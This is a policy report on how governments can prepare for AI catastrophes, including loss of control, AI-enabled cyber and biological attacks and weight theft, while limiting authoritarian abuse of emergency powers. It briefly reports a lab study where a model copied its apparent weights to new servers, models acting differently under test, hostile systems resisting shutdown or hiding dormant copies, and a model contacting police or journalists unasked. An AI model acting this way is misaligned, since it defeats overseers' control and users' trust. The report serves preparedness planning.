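# How governments can prepare for AI catastrophes without making authoritarian rule more likely

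## What would a government have to do in an AI catastrophe, and why is its power a worry?

AI emergency preparedness means preparing a government to notice and then stop serious harm from artificial intelligence. It borrows from pandemic planning, counter-terrorism and computer security, where officials also have to prepare without knowing exactly what will happen or when. It focuses on catastrophic AI events, which are harms on a national scale or larger in which an AI system is the cause or the decisive tool. Most of the discussion concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and frontier developers, the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

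A government that can stop a dangerous model within hours has power over the company that built it and everyone who relies on it. Officials could use that power for other purposes, a political risk that flood defence mostly doesn't carry.

### The kinds of event

In a loss of control, an AI system acts outside human direction and its operators cannot readily stop it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes an adversarial form, in which the system works against the people trying to stop it, from an accidental form, which requires no hostility. For example, many automated agents might compete for electricity, or for cash in financial markets, and drain the supply before anyone can step in.

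In an AI-enabled cyberattack, people use an AI system to break into computer networks faster than human hackers could, or to break into more of them. At catastrophic scale, the targets would be power grids, banks or hospitals. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing its Astra model, the company wrote that it could not rule out that level of capability.

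An AI-enabled biological attack would start with someone using a model to design or produce a pathogen. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagine that a developer publishes a model and users get round the safeguards meant to stop it answering questions about bioweapons. They add that a model might help design a pathogen unlike any known weapon, and that companies screening orders for synthetic DNA would be unlikely to recognise it.

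Theft of a model's weights harms nobody by itself, but it can make the other events possible. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. They determine how the model processes its input, so a thief who copies them has most of what the developer paid for and can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Wasil and colleagues point out that nobody can "unrelease" weights once they have spread.

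Some of these dangers are closer than others. Theft looks feasible now. *No one is safe* (ProtoThema, 2026) relays a Financial Times report in which two people familiar with security assessments said that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or slightly below level three on a five-level scale devised by RAND, a US research organisation. That rating implies that they can withstand ordinary attacks but remain vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states. Biological misuse is harder to judge. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. It is uncertain how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds novices back.

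Bengio and colleagues concluded from evidence published before December 2025 that the AI systems of that time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control. In one laboratory study, a model copied to new servers what the researchers had presented as its own code and weights. Outside such set-ups, models had trouble with steps like the identity checks for renting cloud computers. Planners should not rely on this conclusion, because it is now a year old and, by the same report's figures, the length of task that AI agents could complete alone had been doubling about every seven months.

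*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Apollo Research, sorts loss of control over AI into three degrees of severity. A "deviation" causes some harm but stays below the economic threshold that US agencies use to mark a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be. Emergency response is mostly about the bounded cases, because ordinary procedures can deal with a deviation and, as Gruetzemacher notes, governments can only try to prevent cases where regaining control is impossible.

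### The five tasks of a response

Gruetzemacher adapts the cycle that NIST, the US standards agency, set out for computer security incidents: detection, verification, containment, removal of the threat and recovery. That cycle gives little attention to the decision officials have to make, which may be the hardest part in a national-scale event. If we add that step and count removal as part of containment, a government has five tasks: to detect, understand, decide, contain and recover.

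Detection means learning that something is wrong while there is still time to act. One example from autumn 2026 involves Artex, an AI tool that a Chinese engineer released for cyber defence and hackers then used for attacks. According to Sambad English's *China-linked hackers suspected of breaching CIA, FBI systems using AI tool*, which relays New York Times reporting, the security firm CrowdStrike said in October that a China-connected group had used Artex against more than 200 organisations. The FBI issued an alert on 13 November. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends US civilian networks, followed on 30 November and said it had responded to numerous incidents at federal, state and infrastructure bodies. These are the dates of public statements, and any of the three may have known earlier. Still, CrowdStrike, a private company, could see a pattern across its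 customers that an agency watching only its own networks could not have seen.

Loss of control would be harder to spot. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that detection relies on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with little outside checking, and a model may behave differently in tests than in use.

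Once an alarm has gone off, officials have to work out what the system is doing, who if anyone is directing it, and how far the damage has spread. This can be slow, as the Artex intrusions show. Early in December US officials were "more confident" that China-affiliated hackers had entered systems that the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department use. Yet Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* reported that investigators had not established whether the intruders obtained anything particularly sensitive, and China denied involvement. According to the FBI alert, the intruders in some Artex attacks gained privileged access to a network in under three hours. Officials who wait for a full explanation will usually act after the attacker has moved on.

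Someone therefore has to make decisions with partial evidence. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an unreleased frontier model that copies itself onto computers rented from a cloud company. The government would need to know which agency is responsible, whom that agency must consult, and what law lets it make the cloud company switch the machines off. If it has not settled these questions beforehand, it will have to do so while the model is running. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, so a timid official could wait too long and an ambitious one could call anything an emergency.

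Containment stops the harm from spreading. In Gruetzemacher's scheme, the measures grow with the danger. At the lowest level, an operator isolates a single system. At higher levels, authorities split networks into separate segments or deny the system computing power. In the most extreme case, they shut off electricity, accepting terrible damage to prevent something worse. Containment also has to remove the threat, because a hostile system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices that would restart once the authorities relaxed. A model whose weights are already public cannot be recalled, as Bengio and colleagues stress, so the effort has to shift to protecting its likely targets.

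Recovery means repairing the damage done by both the event and the response. After a shutdown of data centres, a government might have to get food and medicine deliveries moving again. A power cut on the scale of Gruetzemacher's worst case would affect people on life-support equipment. Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery partly by whether it preserves continuity of government. That test is useful for more than efficiency, because a country has not fully recovered if its leaders keep the powers they took during the crisis, even once electricity is restored.

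### Who holds what a response needs

Much of what these tasks require lies outside government. Developers have the weights, the test results and the records of how people use their models, and they can switch off their services. Cloud providers know who is renting their machines and can disconnect them. The operators of power grids, hospitals and payment systems know which parts of their networks can run alone and how to restart the rest. Public agencies have intelligence about what foreign states intend, experience in defending secrets, and legal authority.

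In an AI catastrophe, a government would have to coordinate its response with AI companies. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that discoveries by AI companies, which it did not describe, posed a significant threat to some of the encryption that protects banking and government communications. The companies had made the discoveries and the agency had to judge what they meant for the country, so neither could have handled the matter alone. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* argues that Australia should write a dedicated plan that includes AI companies, experts and data centre operators, because otherwise officials will fall back on arrangements for ordinary cyber incidents, which involve the wrong people.

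A government that needs something from a company can ask for it, buy it or, failing that, compel the company to hand it over. Asking or buying may be enough in a slow crisis, but officials will want to use compulsion in a fast one. For example, Wasil and colleagues considered a scenario in which an AI system's research was rapidly improving its own successors. Their plan would have the US government halt the work and secure the weights within 48 hours, and they thought it likely that nationalisation of AI development would follow. They offered this as speculation about one extreme scenario, and it may be sound advice there, but it would also give whoever was president control of the most powerful technology of the time.

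### The opposite worry

Authoritarian risk is the chance that those in office use state power to entrench themselves, escape legal limits or punish opponents. Powers and tools for acting fast against AI harms can raise this risk fairly directly. A government that can order a cloud company to cut off a runaway model could use the same power to cut off a newspaper that criticises it. Officials who can order any model off the market can threaten a company that refuses them a favour. Usage records that might help officials find a bioweapon plot would also show them which citizens had asked how to organise a strike. A ruler who expected to lose an election could claim that an AI emergency made it unsafe to hold one.

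People who want governments to prepare also take the danger of concentrated power seriously. Mengesha and colleagues list it among their four most severe classes of AI threat, alongside loss of control and AI-enabled biological and cyber attacks. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue for building up government capacity on a very large scale, but they deliberately leave out wider emergency powers. They cite a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which they think the government appeared to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish a domestic company for lawful positions in a contract negotiation. They concede that a government might need those same powers in a real emergency.

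China shows that emergency procedures depend little on the kind of state that runs them. Its emergency law divides the work into prevention, warning, response and recovery, much as a democracy might, and its national plan of February 2025 put AI security incidents on the same watch list as earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). China's one-party government is far older than the plan, so this is not evidence that preparing for disasters produces authoritarian rule. But even a well-designed emergency procedure does not protect against abuse by the officials who run it. That protection has to come from elsewhere, such as courts, legislatures, a free press or limits in the law that grants the power.

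A government's technical capacity to deal with AI is different from its coercive authority. Technical capacity is the information, skilled people, tools and rehearsed procedures it has for understanding and handling AI harms. Coercive authority is the legal power to compel or forbid. For example, scientists in a government laboratory might test a new model and find that it gives a beginner workable instructions for making a dangerous virus. The scientists, their equipment and their findings are technical capacity, while an order forbidding the company to offer the model is coercive authority. A state can have either one without the other. If it has only the laboratory, it can warn the company and the public but can't make them act on the warning. If it has only the legal power, a minister can ban a harmless model or allow a lethal one, and nobody in the government will be able to show that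 the decision was wrong.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) asks the US government to build its ability to spot emerging risks, adjust policy quickly, and manage incidents. Much of this is capacity in the sense of the laboratory example, and Winter and Bullock believe that such measures can protect citizens without making the state correspondingly more dangerous to them. This is plausible, but the laboratory example makes it look stronger than it is. The scientists may need a law to get access to the model, and a government that knows more can also direct its orders more precisely, whether at the right targets or at its enemies. Each measure therefore needs to be judged separately on whether it helps a government protect people from an AI catastrophe without also helping those in office hold on to power or abuse it.

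## Which capabilities do governments need, and which do they lack?

Researchers usually identify the capabilities governments need in an AI catastrophe by writing a scenario, working out what officials would have to do at each stage, and checking whether anyone could do it today. A capability might be tracing an attack to its source or getting a cloud company to switch off a customer's machines. The findings depend heavily on which scenarios they choose, and the first studies used very few.

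### What studies of the United States found

In July 2024, Wasil and colleagues examined how the US government would handle three scenarios: runaway AI research, stolen model weights, and a public model that helps users make biological weapons. For each, they asked how the government would find out, whether the news would reach someone senior enough to act, and what that person could do.

Researchers found weaknesses at every step in how the US government would learn of a dangerous AI capability and respond to it. An executive order from President Biden required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results. But if engineers noticed during development that a model was alarmingly good at designing pathogens, the company didn't have to tell anyone unless a formal test had shown it. A junior official who heard about it might not know whom to call. A senior official might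 dismiss the warning, especially if it was about a model's ability to do AI research, which doesn't sound dangerous. The government's National Preparedness Report didn't mention AI.

Several of Wasil and colleagues' ten recommendations were cheap, such as regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline whose operators understand AI, and emergency drills. They also wanted auditors stationed inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. They inferred these weaknesses from the rules of the time and did not test officials. RAND has since come closer to doing so with its "Day After AGI" exercises. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most mental work. Participants play the president's senior security advisers, who learn of an acute crisis linked to frontier AI and have to recommend a response.

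In 2025, Somani and colleagues found that governments and developers had no common way to analyse the danger of losing control of an AI system, and did not agree on which abilities could lead to it or what the best warning signs would be. Firewalls and malware detection would still be essential but might not be enough, and containment could fail if a system had gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. If so, a government can't make up for slow detection with stronger shutdown powers.

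By November 2025 the Biden-era reporting duty was gone. According to CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), developers by then shared information with the federal government only voluntarily, and some shared much more than others. OpenAI and Anthropic routinely gave early access to their main models to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and to CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, which began as the AI Safety Institute and was then called CAISI. Google's and xAI's published notes on their latest models did not mention sharing anything with the government.

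CNAS also gives reasons why the willing companies might stop. A developer that looks hard for dangers can make its own model seem worse than a rival's. Anthropic drew criticism when it disclosed that Claude Opus 4, in tests that encouraged it to take the initiative, often tried to report a user's serious misconduct to police or journalists. In later tests, other leading models sometimes did the same. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer not to work with the government on chemical, biological and nuclear assessments because of the possible liability.

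Spotting emerging risks comes first among the three abilities that CNAS wants the government to build, because many of the remedies take a long time to build and have little to do with AI itself. A warning that arrives with the attack leaves too little time to strengthen defences for power grids or improve protection against disease.

The United States was still improvising in 2026. According to the think tank IFP, the White House hastily set up a task force after Anthropic released its Mythos model, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency still had no access to the model. The White House's AI Action Plan had called for better AI incident response in July 2025. Ten months later, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) presented the federal work on it as "Sketching the Problem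 Space". The Future Society, a non-profit, points out that three jurisdictions now require companies to report AI incidents, but no federal plan covers what to do when a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

### Planning without knowing what is likely

All these studies concentrate on a few selected dangers. Governments do much the same when they rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this fails for AI, because expert estimates of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude and new abilities can appear abruptly. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and any risk estimated to occur less than once in 100,000 years. Such a list can easily omit a danger whose timing or probability nobody can estimate.

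A government can rank risks well and still be poorly prepared for them. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and a pandemic did come. But the UK had not planned for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, as they did with Covid-19, and this weakened its response.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore start with how governments would respond. Officials may have no idea how likely a model is to copy itself onto rented computers, but they can say who would notice and who could stop it. A capability that is useful in many scenarios is worth having whichever one comes true. US defence planners and Dutch flood engineers already work this way.

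A careless selection of scenarios would bring the bias back. Of the 15 national planning scenarios that US emergency planners used in the 2000s, 12 were about terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities they produced. To avoid this, Mengesha and colleagues describe each class of threat with three yes-or-no questions, called axes, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations of answers.

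For loss of control, the team asks whether few or many actors have the AI capability, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself repeatedly. For cyberattacks, it asks whether someone intends the harm, whether few or many actors have the capability, and whether the AI system acts without human approval. For the other two classes, biological threats and concentration of power, one question is whether the actor has legitimate authority. When several scenarios fit the same combination of answers, the team uses the most severe. Eight combinations in each of the four classes would give 32 scenarios, but the finished library has slightly fewer than 30.

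In this framework, a capability is a function, such as "contain", applied to a target, such as "deployment". "Contain × deployment" means cutting off or restricting a model that customers are already using, and "contain × compute" means cutting off the computing power it runs on. The full list has 65 such pairs.

### How the scoring works

A rater takes one capability and one scenario and answers three yes-or-no questions, called gates. The rater then scores the capability on two three-point scales. Each scenario also has its own severity score.

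| Symbol | What it records | Values |
|---|---|---|
| A (applicable) | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? | 0 or 1 |
| D (deployable) | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | 0 or 1 |
| N (necessary) | Would the response fail without it, for lack of a substitute? | 0 or 1 |
| E (effectiveness) | How much does it change the outcome? | 1 negligible, 2 partial, 3 major |
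| X (externalities) | How much harm does using it do? | 1 money and effort only, 2 significant, 3 severe |
| S (severity) | How bad is the scenario? | 1 national, 2 global catastrophe, 3 threat to human existence |

If A is 0, the rater leaves the other ratings blank. A government then picks a decision rule that fits its priorities. A capability's score is the share of the library's scenarios in which it meets that rule's condition.

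| Rule | Condition in each scenario | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | A = 1, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 | Help without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | E = 3, X ≤ 2 | Measures that change the course of the crisis |
| Do-no-harm | E ≥ 2, X = 1 | Help that costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | N = 1, E ≥ 2 | Help that nothing else can replace |
| Worst-case | N = 1, E ≥ 2, S = 3 | The same, in the most severe scenarios only |

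Here is an example with invented ratings. Criminals are using a commercial model to attack hospitals, and the government is considering contain × deployment, which would cut off access to the model. The scenario creates a need for this capability, so A = 1. It would stop the attack, so E = 3. However, some of those hospitals use the model to organise emergency care, so their patients would face unsafe waits for two days. This harm is worse than a financial cost but ends when the service returns, so X = 2. The capability passes the no-regret test because A = 1, E is at least 2 and X is no more than 2. It fails the do-no-harm test, which requires X = 1.

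Suppose the library has four scenarios. The capability is at least partly effective in three, with X = 2 in two and X = 1 in one, and is not needed in the fourth. Its no-regret score is 3/4 and its do-no-harm score is 1/4. A government that accepts temporary harm to bystanders would rank it near the top, while a more cautious one would consider other capabilities first.

Raters assume that a government acting in good faith is using the capability, so X measures only the harm from honest use. This omission matters a great deal for authoritarian risk. A system for monitoring how people use AI might do no harm beyond its expense when used honestly, and so pass do-no-harm easily, yet be well suited to a president who wanted to watch opponents. Mengesha and colleagues describe the strategy behind do-no-harm as "misuse-averse", but the rule would need a second scale, measuring the harm from abuse,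 to deserve that name.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues have tried the method on 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings of each. They call the trial underpowered and treat its rankings as tentative.

Institutional mobilisation (getting the responsible public bodies to work on the crisis) and joint action with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government could therefore start on both before it has settled how much risk it will accept. They propose two inexpensive steps: naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis in advance, and checking which contacts with AI companies and allied regulators already exist.

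This agreement between the rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because four of the five include the condition E ≥ 2 and so were likely to favour similar capabilities. The ranking changed sharply under decisive-only, which requires E = 3. Institutional mobilisation met that rule in only 4% of scenarios, while contain × deployment met it in 32%, the highest share of any capability. Coordination seems to help in almost every scenario but rarely ends a crisis by itself. The capabilities needed only in the existential scenarios were also all forms of containment, applied to compute, models, deployment and infrastructure. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to prepare for AI catastrophes without coercive authority, because containment often means forcing someone to switch something off.

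Loss of control was the most demanding threat. Some scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, whereas biological scenarios needed few. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of the capabilities may in effect have nothing, which is probably too strong. N can only be 0 or 1, so it cannot represent a response that partly works. A country that can shut down its own data centres but has no agreement with its neighbours is better off than one that can do neither.

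The pilot also compared the capabilities each scenario would require with those a government could improvise. The shortfall was larger for loss of control (62%) and concentration of power (57%) than for biological threats (38%) and cyberattacks (36%). This is plausible, since states already have public health agencies and cyber defence teams but nothing similar for loss of control. However, ratings for scenarios in which no state has ever acted are informed guesses.

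Leaving out likelihood causes problems too. Every scenario counts equally, so a capability that helps in eight far-fetched scenarios outranks one that helps in two likely ones, and adding more scenarios of one kind raises the score of whatever capabilities they require. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of scenarios in their library implicitly weights the results. Their method is best for finding capabilities a government has overlooked, and much less useful for dividing a budget. It also doesn't assess what any particular country can already do.

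### What governments have in place

The widest survey of that is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from a Beijing-based organisation. Its researchers used public documents to rate 24 countries on 22 indicators, with a cut-off of 31 August 2026. For each indicator they checked a list of facts and assigned a tier from S, the highest, to D. These are the tests for incident response:

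| Tier | What the researchers had to find |
|---|---|
| S | An emergency plan covering AI and a review after an incident; rules for coordination between agencies or a record of recovery; an exercise or a real response |
| A | A plan covering AI; coordination rules, a review or a record of recovery; an exercise or a real response |
| B | A plan covering AI, and at least one of coordination rules, an exercise or a real response |
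| C | A plan covering AI, an exercise or a real response |
| D | None of these |

Around 40% of the countries reached tier S or A. Sixteen of the 24 reached those tiers for monitoring risks, but only six did for incident reporting. Tier A for incident reporting requires an official channel, a legal duty to report and a public record of at least one case. Seven countries reached tier S or A for sharing information and holding exercises across borders.

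These tiers measure what a government has written down and published more than whether it could cope with a catastrophe. A country can reach tier A with a plan, a coordination rule and a response to one minor incident, because the definition of an AI incident includes property loss and violations of rights. An excellent plan would earn no credit if it were secret. Still, tier A is easy enough to reach that missing it is informative, and more than half the countries missed it.

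China has gone furthest in writing AI into its general emergency system. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines for generative AI emergencies, which sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines follow the four phases of the country's emergency law. Companies are to prepare for emergencies, monitor their models continuously, act quickly when something goes wrong and assess their response afterwards. Regulators can also move fast. When companies and local governments took up an AI agent called OpenClaw in early 2026, central authorities soon restricted it in state agencies and state-owned firms over data security concerns.

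China is weak at identifying dangerous models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes rules that mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. Developers must check a model for 31 risks before release, including discrimination and unfair commercial practices, but they do not have to test whether it could help build a weapon or escape control. The paper recommends requiring such tests and making developers commit in advance to specific precautions if a model reaches a dangerous level. These changes would strengthen prevention and early warning, the first two phases, more than response and recovery.

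The UK, by contrast, has experienced testers in UK AISI and a mature process for checking its readiness for emergencies, but it has hardly applied that process to AI. In 2026, its National Capabilities Assessment examined all 23 of the government's response capabilities. Yet the national risk register classifies AI as a chronic risk, one that builds up slowly, and Mengesha and colleagues could find no body responsible for working out what an AI emergency would require across departments. In June 2026, the Government Office for Science published five scenarios for the world in 2030, but they describe how AI might develop without covering what the state would have to do about it.

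The United States is in a similar position. It has skilled testers at CAISI and long experience of disaster planning, but no federal plan for dealing with a dangerous AI model.

Australia has promised to handle AI incidents within its existing crisis framework, which assigns a lead minister and a plan to each type of hazard. According to an article in Open Forum, AI incidents don't fit any of these types well. The nearest is a cyber incident, which the framework defines as an event affecting the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems. If someone used a chatbot's instructions to make a biological weapon, nobody would have broken into a system, and the cybersecurity minister would be leading the response to a problem the cyber plan doesn't describe.

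The same article calls China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. That is hard to reconcile with the later ratings, which put 40% of 24 countries, or nine or ten, in tier S or A. Every country in those tiers must have some emergency plan or procedure that covers AI, though most of these documents may be narrower than a national plan. Australia could write a national plan fairly cheaply, but the article also recommends that officials get to know AI developers and data centre operators before a crisis, because most of these companies have never dealt with Australia's emergency managers.

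## What separates a capacity to protect from a power to coerce?

Governments lack some of the knowledge, staff and working relationships they would need in an AI catastrophe. Much of what else they lack is power over other people, such as the ability to make a company switch off a model. Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, think a government can do much of its preparation with knowledge and staff before it needs more power. Their strategy, radical optionality, is to build the government's ability to regulate AI while delaying most regulation.

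### The case for preparing first

The argument has four premises. There is a real possibility that within ten years someone will develop transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody can say with confidence what it will be able to do, what good and harm it will do, or how best to govern it. Governments will oversee it to some degree because it will have military as well as civilian uses. A government needs years to build institutions that can oversee it well.

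If all of that is true, a government that waits for clear evidence of danger will start recruiting scientists and setting up secure channels too late. A government that writes detailed rules now will probably write the wrong ones. Winter and Bullock's example is SB 1047, a California bill of 2024 that would have applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. Had it become law, its threshold would have looked out of date within months, because the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its R1 system. (That figure leaves out the research before the final run, so the comparison flatters their point somewhat.)

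Winter and Bullock use "radical" to describe how much they would spend. They argue that if AI might change the world as much as industrialisation did, a measure with a 95% chance of being useless is still worth paying for. They treat slower innovation as the only drawback that matters. By that reasoning, a measure that also helped a president rule by force would seem harmless as long as it didn't slow innovation. They discuss this danger later, as an objection, but it should be part of the calculation from the start. The 5% chance that a measure helps in a catastrophe has to outweigh the chance that it helps an autocrat.

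Their proposals are also more mixed than the word "capacity" suggests:

| Proposal | What it involves | Legal power it would create |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and transparency | Developers send some information to an agency and publish the rest; audits follow later | To demand information from companies |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff can warn an agency about serious dangers, even if nobody has broken a law | To penalise employers who retaliate |
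| Information sharing | Secure channels between agencies, allies and companies | None |
| Flexible rules | An agency defines "frontier model"; some rules take effect only after a trigger | To change whom the rules cover |
| Testing | More money and a firm legal basis for CAISI, the US testing centre, and support for independent testers | None, while testing is voluntary |
| Security | Voluntary standards for protecting model weights | None directly, but agencies could make them a condition of contracts |
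| Hiring | Better pay, faster recruitment, a reserve of outside experts | None |
| State laws | No blanket federal ban on state AI laws before federal rules exist | None; states keep the power they have |

Most of these would be poor tools for a despot, but flexible rules are the exception. An agency that can redefine "frontier model" to keep up with the technology can also redefine it to cover a company the president dislikes. Winter and Bullock recognize this problem and would limit how much authority the legislature delegates. A company that depends on government contracts also can't easily refuse to follow the "voluntary" security standards.

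### Why wider emergency powers are missing

Winter and Bullock decided against proposing stronger emergency powers. People who worried about AI catastrophes had wanted such powers for years, because a runaway model or an AI-designed disease seems to call for quick action by the executive. Winter and Bullock rule out a large expansion of laws like the Defense Production Act, the 1950 statute that lets a US president direct private industry. They fear abuse, and point to the Anthropic dispute, in which the government took or threatened steps such as shutting the company out of defence supply chains and forcing it to change a model.

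They don't propose repealing any emergency powers, though. A government that took all their advice would enter a catastrophe with its current powers and a much better idea of where to use them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the policies safety advocates favoured keep options open or "tee up a fast reaction in the future". That reaction would surely include some government orders.

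Winter and Bullock argue that many policies make a government better at keeping citizens safe without making it equally better at threatening them. This claim allows for exceptions, and a policy that fits it can still add some danger. Their main example is skill at testing models. Knowing that a model can design a pathogen helps a government a great deal in stopping pathogens but not much in jailing a rival. They can imagine cases in which good testers contribute to a bad outcome, but consider them quite unlikely. That seems right for testing, but they offer no general way to tell which other policies improve protection more than coercion.

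### Who controls the regulators?

Winter and Bullock consider the objection that a well-staffed AI agency might look for reasons to act and so regulate too early or too much. They reply that keeping regulators weak on purpose would be short-sighted, and that elected officials should supervise them. This means oversight by Congress and the White House in the United States, and by the European Parliament in the EU.

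This works well against an overzealous agency, since the president can stop a director who harasses a company out of excessive caution. But the director may be harassing the company on the president's behalf, so it is a poor safeguard against authoritarian risk. That leaves Congress, and Winter and Bullock stress how hard it is to pass federal laws: only 27 bills became law in 2023. Congress can still hold hearings and withhold money, but it would struggle to take back a power that a president was abusing, particularly as the president could veto the bill.

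They add that their measures aren't the sort of weighty powers that lend themselves to abuse. Their list here covers information gathering, whistleblowers, testing, hiring and security, but omits flexible definitions, the proposal for which this reply is least convincing. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who writes the newsletter Import AI, agrees with all their recommendations but doubts this reply, noting that a sufficiently motivated government tends to find a far more forceful version of a power than its drafters had in mind. In a shorter restatement in July, Bullock (2026) said he couldn't promise that nobody would abuse the new authorities.

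A related objection is that voters have less say when agencies act faster by skipping public consultation or writing rules that Congress would otherwise have to write. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this trade-off but argue that an unprepared government could end up doing something much less democratic, like the state-run "AGI Manhattan Project" that the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner has predicted. This may justify preparing in general, but it can't show that any particular rule should skip consultation, since almost any procedure looks democratic compared with a secret military project.

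Their third objection is that a government might use its new capacity to entrench itself and punish its enemies. They take this very seriously. They leave out emergency powers and suggest that governments should be allowed to use only "law-following" AI, meaning systems that refuse illegal orders. Officials would need benchmarks to measure how reliably a system refuses such orders, and a statute would ban the use of systems that did badly.

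An AI system designed to follow the law needs someone to tell it what the law is. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls how the US National Security Agency read the Patriot Act of 2001, which allowed it to collect records "relevant" to an investigation. The agency decided that every phone record in America was relevant because some of them might prove useful one day, and it ran the programme for years with a secret court's approval. An AI system that followed the law as the government and that court understood it would have helped the agency collect those records. Law-following AI would still be useful against crude abuses, such as an order to falsify an election count.

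### The case against any safety apparatus

Other critics think preparing for AI catastrophes will enlarge the state, whatever planners intend. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the website of the research group fast.ai, warned that regulation that centralised power in the name of safety could undo the gains of the Enlightenment. It recommended regulating high-risk uses of AI while keeping models open, so that many people could help find and counter threats.

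In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) uses nuclear technology as a warning. Governments regulated it strictly, and as a result they kept the weapons, raced each other to build more, and cracked down on civilian use. Tabarrok expects the same with AI, because governments with military ambitions will keep its most dangerous uses for themselves. This is a serious argument against a licensing system that exempts the army, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to publish their safety tests, because that rule would give the army nothing it didn't already have.

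Patel goes further and predicts that would-be despots will abuse any regulatory framework for AI risk, partly because its key terms are so vague. An AI regulator would also have authority over what a future government will most want to control, since people will increasingly get their news, advice and work through AI. Patel prefers bans on specific harmful acts, such as cyberattacks, along with laws against government abuses like AI-powered mass surveillance. But he concedes that some regulation is coming, and that it could help because a company that slows down for safety loses ground to rivals that don't. He says he doesn't know how to design a regulator that wouldn't tempt governments to abuse it.

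He also gives evidence that a president who wants to hurt an AI company can already hold up permits for the power stations its data centres need, bring antitrust cases, or pressure its suppliers through their government contracts. This complicates his case, because a small new testing office would then add little to a vindictive president's power, so refusing to create it would do little to protect companies.

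In *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, Wiblin (2026) argues that "more control" and "less control" are far too crude as categories, and that what matters is how the government gets involved and on what terms. Wiblin is replying to critics who accused supporters of AI regulation of hypocrisy for wanting government control and then complaining when the Pentagon exercised it. Someone can support a law that lets a fire chief close streets for public safety and still object when the chief closes streets to collect bribes. This answers the charge of hypocrisy but not Patel, who would say that a town with a history of corrupt fire chiefs should think twice before passing the law.

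Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, usefully distinguishes regulating AI from owning it. A regulator can tell companies to stop or go without building or controlling any AI. The US aviation regulator, for example, certifies aircraft without making them, which leaves room for many manufacturers. Carlsmith is much more worried about plans that merge AI development into a single national or international project, or that rely on one country's military supremacy. He also thinks the surveillance needed to ensure that nobody was secretly developing better AI algorithms would quickly become frightening in itself. He acknowledges that the authority to stop companies is still a form of power, but it gives its holder less power than owning the technology would.

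Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo, both former OpenAI employees, disagreed about AI regulation in the comments under Tabarrok's essay. Ngo thought the rules favored by people who considered disaster very likely had a significant chance of leading to totalitarianism. Kokotajlo thought some kinds of regulation would make totalitarianism less likely. He wanted companies to tell the public what their most advanced internal systems could do, so that nobody could run a secret project to build AGI. They were largely discussing different measures, so both could easily be right.

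### Does an unprepared government act more harshly?

Winter and Bullock's best reply to people who fear the state is that a weak, ignorant government can be more dangerous in a crisis than a competent one. If officials can't tell which model is causing harm, they may shut down all of them. Bullock suggests that AI companies should therefore want a capable regulator, which could at least act in a targeted way if public demand for regulation surges.

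*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays about AI and human power, makes a similar case while strongly opposing centralisation. It argues that catastrophes have historically given governments the chance to grab power, and that a bad enough AI disaster would make extreme proposals politically possible. One example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. The series concludes that anyone who values liberty should work hard to prevent disasters, using defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and testing wastewater for new diseases, but it rejects locking down AI laboratories.

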